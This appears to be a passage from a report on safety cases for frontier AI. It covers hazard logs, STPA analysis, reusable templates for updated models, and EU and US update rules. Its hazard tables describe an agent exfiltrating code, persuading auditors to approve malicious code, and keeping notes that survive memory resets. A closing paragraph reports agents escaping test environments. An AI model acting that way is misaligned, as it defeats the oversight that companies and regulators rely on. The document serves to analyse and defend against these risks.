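One counter-case concerned how companies handle updates. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A bad update sent through a trusted channel was enough to cause this damage, without any stealth. Model updates raise a similar problem for safety evidence, because test results for one version do not guarantee the safety of the next unless the company controls its changes and repeats the relevant tests.

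### Keeping the case in operation

Barrett and colleagues recommend that an operational safety case specify which events require a new assessment, how operating data reach the hazard log, and under what conditions the argument stops applying. The invented entry below shows how a company might record this information for an AI agent that writes software.

| Field | Entry F-008, version 2 |
|---|---|
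| Hazard | The agent sends confidential code outside the company |
| System | Model A-5.1 with coding tool build 40, read access to two repositories and no web access |
| Users | 300 engineers in one division |
| Dependent claim | G4: the agent cannot send code outside the company without detection |
| Evidence | Safeguard test ST-22, on this model and tool build |
| Operating data | Weekly count of blocked connections, which the security team adds to this entry |
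| Triggers for reassessment | A new model or tool build, access to another repository, more users, or any connection that gets past the block |
| Limit on the evidence | Claim G4 reopens if a model scores above 20% on the company's stealth tests |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027, unless a trigger comes first |

The score limit covers the abilities that developers are trying to improve. A successor model might pass the same safeguard test but be good enough at stealth to make the test unreliable. The company has to set this limit before it sees the result, as with the prior for the shuttle brakes.

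The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the top-level claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers could not find out whether DeepMind had an unpublished system model or hazard log, which teams used the AI model, or how it was supervised. They had to define severe harm themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

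This limits what the review can show. A missing document is a fault in the published case, but it doesn't prove that the company never did the work. The reviewers also applied the standards for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. With closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, instead of spending weeks building substitutes.

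The review is good evidence that outsiders can find important gaps in a few months. It is weaker evidence for Assurance 2.0, because Bloomfield co-developed the method and no second team spent the same time reviewing the case without it. Barrett and colleagues want trusted outsiders to run tests themselves and inspect logs in future reviews. Where companies can't allow this, they want them to at least provide detailed descriptions of the system, sample logs and examples of near misses.

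### STPA inside an AI company

Simon Mylius was also concerned about missing hazard analysis. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), he applied STPA to a frontier AI system and noted that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, expert forecasts and internal discussions, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

Mylius used the situation in Korbak's sketch, where an AI company lets an agent run research experiments on secret code. He listed 18 hazards and gave examples of possible causes for one of them, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company.

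| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards team delays shutting the agent down after it tries to send data out | Managers want urgent research finished, and security staff lack the authority to overrule them | Organisational |
| A human auditor approves malicious code | The agent has persuaded the auditor that the code is trustworthy | Human |
| A command to clear the agent's memory has no effect | The reset software has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is empty | Technical |
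| The agent stores notes in files that survive a memory reset | The automated code review does not look for many small, unnecessary changes | Technical |

The organisational cause best shows the method's value. Mylius's control structure included the company's teams as well as its software, so he could find that the security team would lose an argument with the head of research, which no test of the model could reveal.

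These causes go beyond Korbak's sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius did not ask another group to analyse the same system in an ordinary workshop, so the study doesn't show how many of the causes such a group would have missed. He accepted that other systematic methods might find them too. He worked from a published scenario and recommended that companies try STPA on a real system.

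Mylius proposed building the safety case directly from the analysis, which would make it easier to update. Claims about losses come at the top, followed by hazards, unsafe actions and their causes, and finally evidence about safeguards. For example, if the company gives the agent access to email, an engineer can add the new connection to the diagram, see which commands and feedback it affects, and follow the links to the claims that need review. However, his analysis leaves out the work before deployment, the same gap that the York researchers criticised.

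Companies may object to the cost. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the estimate rests on Google's own judgement about past incidents on conventional services.

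### Templates for models that keep changing

If every model update requires a new safety case, developers will look for ways to reuse the old one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and proposed a set of reusable templates and argument patterns in January 2026. One pattern is for systems that change continually. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update, and it needs four kinds of support:

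1. The developer followed its change-control procedure and can reverse the update.
2. The new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests.
3. Safety performance indicators stay within limits set in advance.
4. An audit trail shows who checked and approved the revised safety case.

The test comparison needs a stricter rule. Lee and colleagues ask for no statistically significant decline, but a small test can easily miss a real one. If an update raised the share of dangerous requests that a model answers from 2% to 4%, a developer using 200 test prompts for each version would have at most about a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. It would be safer to require evidence that any decline is smaller than a fixed limit. Another of their patterns uses this approach to compare an AI system with the process it replaces.

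Lee and colleagues tried that other pattern on a government system for assessing contract bids, in which a language model replaced one of two human reviewers. In 200 artificial cases, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8% of the time. They concluded that the new process was no worse and, with 95% confidence, that its inconsistency was below their 5% limit.

If these figures are shares of the 200 cases, each represents about six disagreements. The true rate could then be nearly 6%, so the result would not support the claimed confidence. The case study also ended before any model update, so it did not test the pattern for continual change. That pattern would have mattered because an outside company supplied the language model and the government could not control changes to it.

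Lee and colleagues acknowledge that keeping safety cases current will be difficult at the scale of frontier AI. Live systems produce more evidence than people can check, and automatically revising a large argument takes a lot of computation. Developers also lack common standards and reliable tools for managing the data. Their proposed solution includes software to build safety cases, a separate checking system for regulators and a registry of approved versions. The registry would at least let an auditor see which version applied on the day of an incident.

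### Rules on updating the documents

By late 2026 some developers had formal duties to update their risk documents, though not to write safety cases. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds more detailed duties for models that pose systemic risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have to explain in a *model report* why they are going ahead with deployment. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026.

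| Rule | Document | When the developer must review or update it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Model report | When it has reason to think the justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. For its most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework | Assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may no longer be adequate |
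| California SB 53 | Large developer's safety framework | Review at least once a year. It must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| California SB 53 | Public report on a model | With each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| California SB 53 | Large developer's summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

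The EU code comes closest to a through-life safety case. It gives new abilities, new uses and serious incidents as examples of reasons to update the report. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the developer has to finish it before putting the changed model on the market. Each revised report needs a version number and a list of changes. But neither the code nor SB 53 requires numbered hazards linked to claims and tests, so a company could meet its deadlines with a long document in which nobody can trace the effects of a change.

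New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). California is still working out how to apply its own law, and in *Trust but Verify* (2026) the Carnegie Endowment expects the state's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere.

Britain, where much of this practice began, has no comparable law for frontier AI. AISI is not a regulator and wants to help develop best practice without imposing requirements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the British framework. One was the lack of evidence, before release, that a model is safe. The committee also found that nobody had to verify companies' safety claims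 independently, and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee AISI access to new models before release.

A duty to produce evidence before release would fill only part of the gap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. An agent that escapes during testing can do harm before its developer has written a case for release. The committee therefore listed weak controls on training, containment and internal use as a separate gap.
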